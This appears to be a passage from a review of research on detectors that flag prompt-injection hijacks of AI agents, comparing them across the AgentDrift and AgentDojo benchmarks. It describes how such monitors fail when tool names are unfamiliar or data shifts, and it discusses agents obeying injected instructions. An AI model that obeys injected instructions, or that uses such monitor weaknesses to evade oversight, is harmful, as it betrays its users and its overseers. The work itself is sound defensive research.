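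Abbasi and colleagues lowered coverage by hiding tool names at random. When every name was known, the tool sequence had the highest AUROC of the three detectors that don't read text (0.936), followed by behaviour and tools (0.879) and behaviour alone (0.830). Hiding every name reversed this order, as the tool sequence fell to 0.674 and behaviour and tools to 0.787, while behaviour alone stayed at 0.830. The reversal happened between 78% and 48% coverage, so an operator who picked the best detector from an ordinary test could end up with the worst one after replacing about half the agent's tools.

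The main cause was inputs that were absent from the training data. The tool-sequence detector represents any unfamiliar tool with a single "unknown" token, but no training run contained that token, so the network never learned how to treat it. In the behaviour-and-tools detector, a run with no familiar tools has a count of zero for every tool. When Abbasi and colleagues held out a whole domain, the formula turned those zeros into an extra 1.65 to 1.90 on the log-odds, which multiplies the estimated odds of an attack by about five to seven. Hiding all names therefore raised the false-alarm rate from 19% to 66% for behaviour and tools, and from 5% to 74% for the tool sequence.

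As a fairly simple remedy, Abbasi and colleagues replaced 20% of the tool names with the unknown token during training, so that the network learned to work without them. Its AUROC with all names hidden rose from 0.674 to 0.794, its false-alarm rate stayed below about 7%, and its performance on the ordinary split did not drop.

Thresholds can fail even when the inputs are familiar. Step embeddings represent a new tool's name as ordinary text, and they ranked runs well in every new domain. But with the threshold set in training, recall fell to 35% in banking and 62% in email, and false alarms rose to 5–11% in the other three domains.

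This is an extreme test because AgentDrift's five domains share no tools. A similar experiment that held out one group of AgentDojo tasks at a time did not consistently reproduce the reversal between the two logistic regressions.

Of the three detectors that don't use text, the one based on behaviour alone held up best, but it relied heavily on the length of tool outputs. Without two length features, its AUROC in new domains fell by 0.11 to 0.22. Even the benign steps of attacked AgentDrift runs have short outputs, which suggests that the pattern is an artefact of the data generator. In AgentDojo, compromised runs have slightly longer outputs, the opposite of what a detector would learn from AgentDrift.

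#### A different benchmark

No detector trained on AgentDrift did better than chance on AgentDojo. The test used 2,294 compromised and 392 harmless AgentDojo runs from older models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. At its training threshold, the detector using behaviour and tools flagged compromised and harmless runs at almost the same rate (22.5% and 22.4%).

To check whether AgentDojo's logs contain the evidence a detector needs, Abbasi and colleagues trained the same detectors on AgentDojo and tested them on its unseen user tasks. Scores rose to between 0.741 and 0.996, so most of the detectors could learn AgentDojo but couldn't apply what they had learned from AgentDrift to it. The behaviour features were rather weak on AgentDojo even when trained on it.

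The word-count score of 0.996 is less impressive than it looks, because five fixed phrases from AgentDojo's attacks occur in 99.6% of compromised runs and in none of the harmless ones. Searching for those phrases alone would give an AUROC of 0.998. They also occur in 94.7% of unsuccessful attacks, so the search would detect injections whether or not the agent obeyed them.

AlignmentCheck was the only detector that worked on both benchmarks. It checks whether each action serves the user's request, which may be more central to what makes a run a hijack than its length or any phrase in it. The experiment can't confirm this explanation. Meta had already tested the prompt on AgentDojo, so AlignmentCheck's score there may be too high. Llama may also have had an advantage on AgentDrift, because a Llama model wrote that benchmark.

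Even AlignmentCheck's alarms were not reliable across benchmarks. With Claude, it flagged 88% of compromised AgentDojo runs and 4% of harmless ones. If 2% of sessions are attacks, its precision would be 32% (95% interval 20% to 59%). On AgentDrift, the same model and prompt flagged 31% of harmless runs, which lowered precision to 5%. With Llama, precision was below 10% on both benchmarks.

Claude flagged only 6% of unsuccessful attacks in AgentDojo, compared with 21% for Llama and 31% for word counts trained on AgentDojo. Claude's lower rate would benefit an operator whose agent resists most injections.

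These results come from one pair of benchmarks, with transfer tested in only one direction. AgentDrift and AgentDojo differ in their tools, tasks, attacks, sources and definitions of a compromise, so it is unclear which difference caused the failure. The scores also depend on which runs count as harmless. When Abbasi and colleagues counted unsuccessful attacks as harmless, the transferred detectors' AUROC rose to between 0.57 and 0.65. They had seen earlier versions of most of the results before they settled their final analysis plans, but they registered the plan for the AlignmentCheck tests before running the model.

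### Real traffic and informed attackers

Benchmarks can't replace a test on an operator's own logs. AgentDrift contains no real traffic, and Pinjari and Saint-Germain say the decisive test for DriftNet is one on real logs. Real runs may be much longer than AgentDrift's 11-step maximum, and the tools they use may change from month to month. TraceAegis's test inside a technology company comes closer to real use, but its published results include no false-alarm rate.

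An operator can estimate a detector's false-alarm rate on new data without labels if attacks are rare. Nearly every alarm is then false, so the share of sessions flagged is close to the false-alarm rate. Suppose the detector runs silently on 5,000 sessions and flags 150, or 3%. Even if five of those alarms were real attacks, the false-alarm rate would be about 2.9%. Measuring recall requires known attacks, which the operator can run against a test copy of the agent.

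The operator could raise the threshold until the number of alarms is manageable, but this may hide the fact that the detector is failing. Abbasi and colleagues reset thresholds using 200 unlabelled runs from each new domain. The average false-alarm rate for behaviour and tools fell to 22–31%, which is still very high. When they assumed 2% of runs were attacks, recall for the tool sequence was only 12–27%.

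Very little is known about how these detectors perform against attackers who know about them, because only one of the eleven audited evaluations, Praetor's, included such attackers.

### How to judge a new paper

The seven recommendations from Abbasi and colleagues are for researchers who evaluate detectors. Readers can apply many of the same checks to a published score, in roughly this order:

1. **Establish what the score counts.** Get the figures listed at the end of the previous section, then calculate precision for a realistic share of attacks.
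2. **List what the training and test runs have in common.** Look for shared tasks, names, templates, tools and generating models. A random split of repeated tasks is weak evidence for performance on new ones.
3. **Compare the origins of attacked and harmless runs.** They should come from the same models, software and kinds of task. If they don't, the detector may have learned to recognise the source.
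4. **Look for a very simple baseline.** Word counts, run length or a lookup of names will do. If one of these scores nearly as well as the detector, the test set can't show that the detector understands behaviour.
5. **Check the harmless runs.** Besides resisted injections and hard negatives, they should ideally include some runs that match an attack in everything except the malicious instruction.
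6. **Calculate tool coverage.** If the test used only familiar tools, expect both rankings and thresholds to change when an agent gets new ones.
7. **Find a test on a second dataset.** The researchers should keep the original threshold and also train the same method on the second dataset, to show that the task is learnable there.
8. **Look for real logs and attackers who adapt to the detector.** If the paper has neither, treat its score as a reason to try the detector on your own agent, with automatic blocking switched off.
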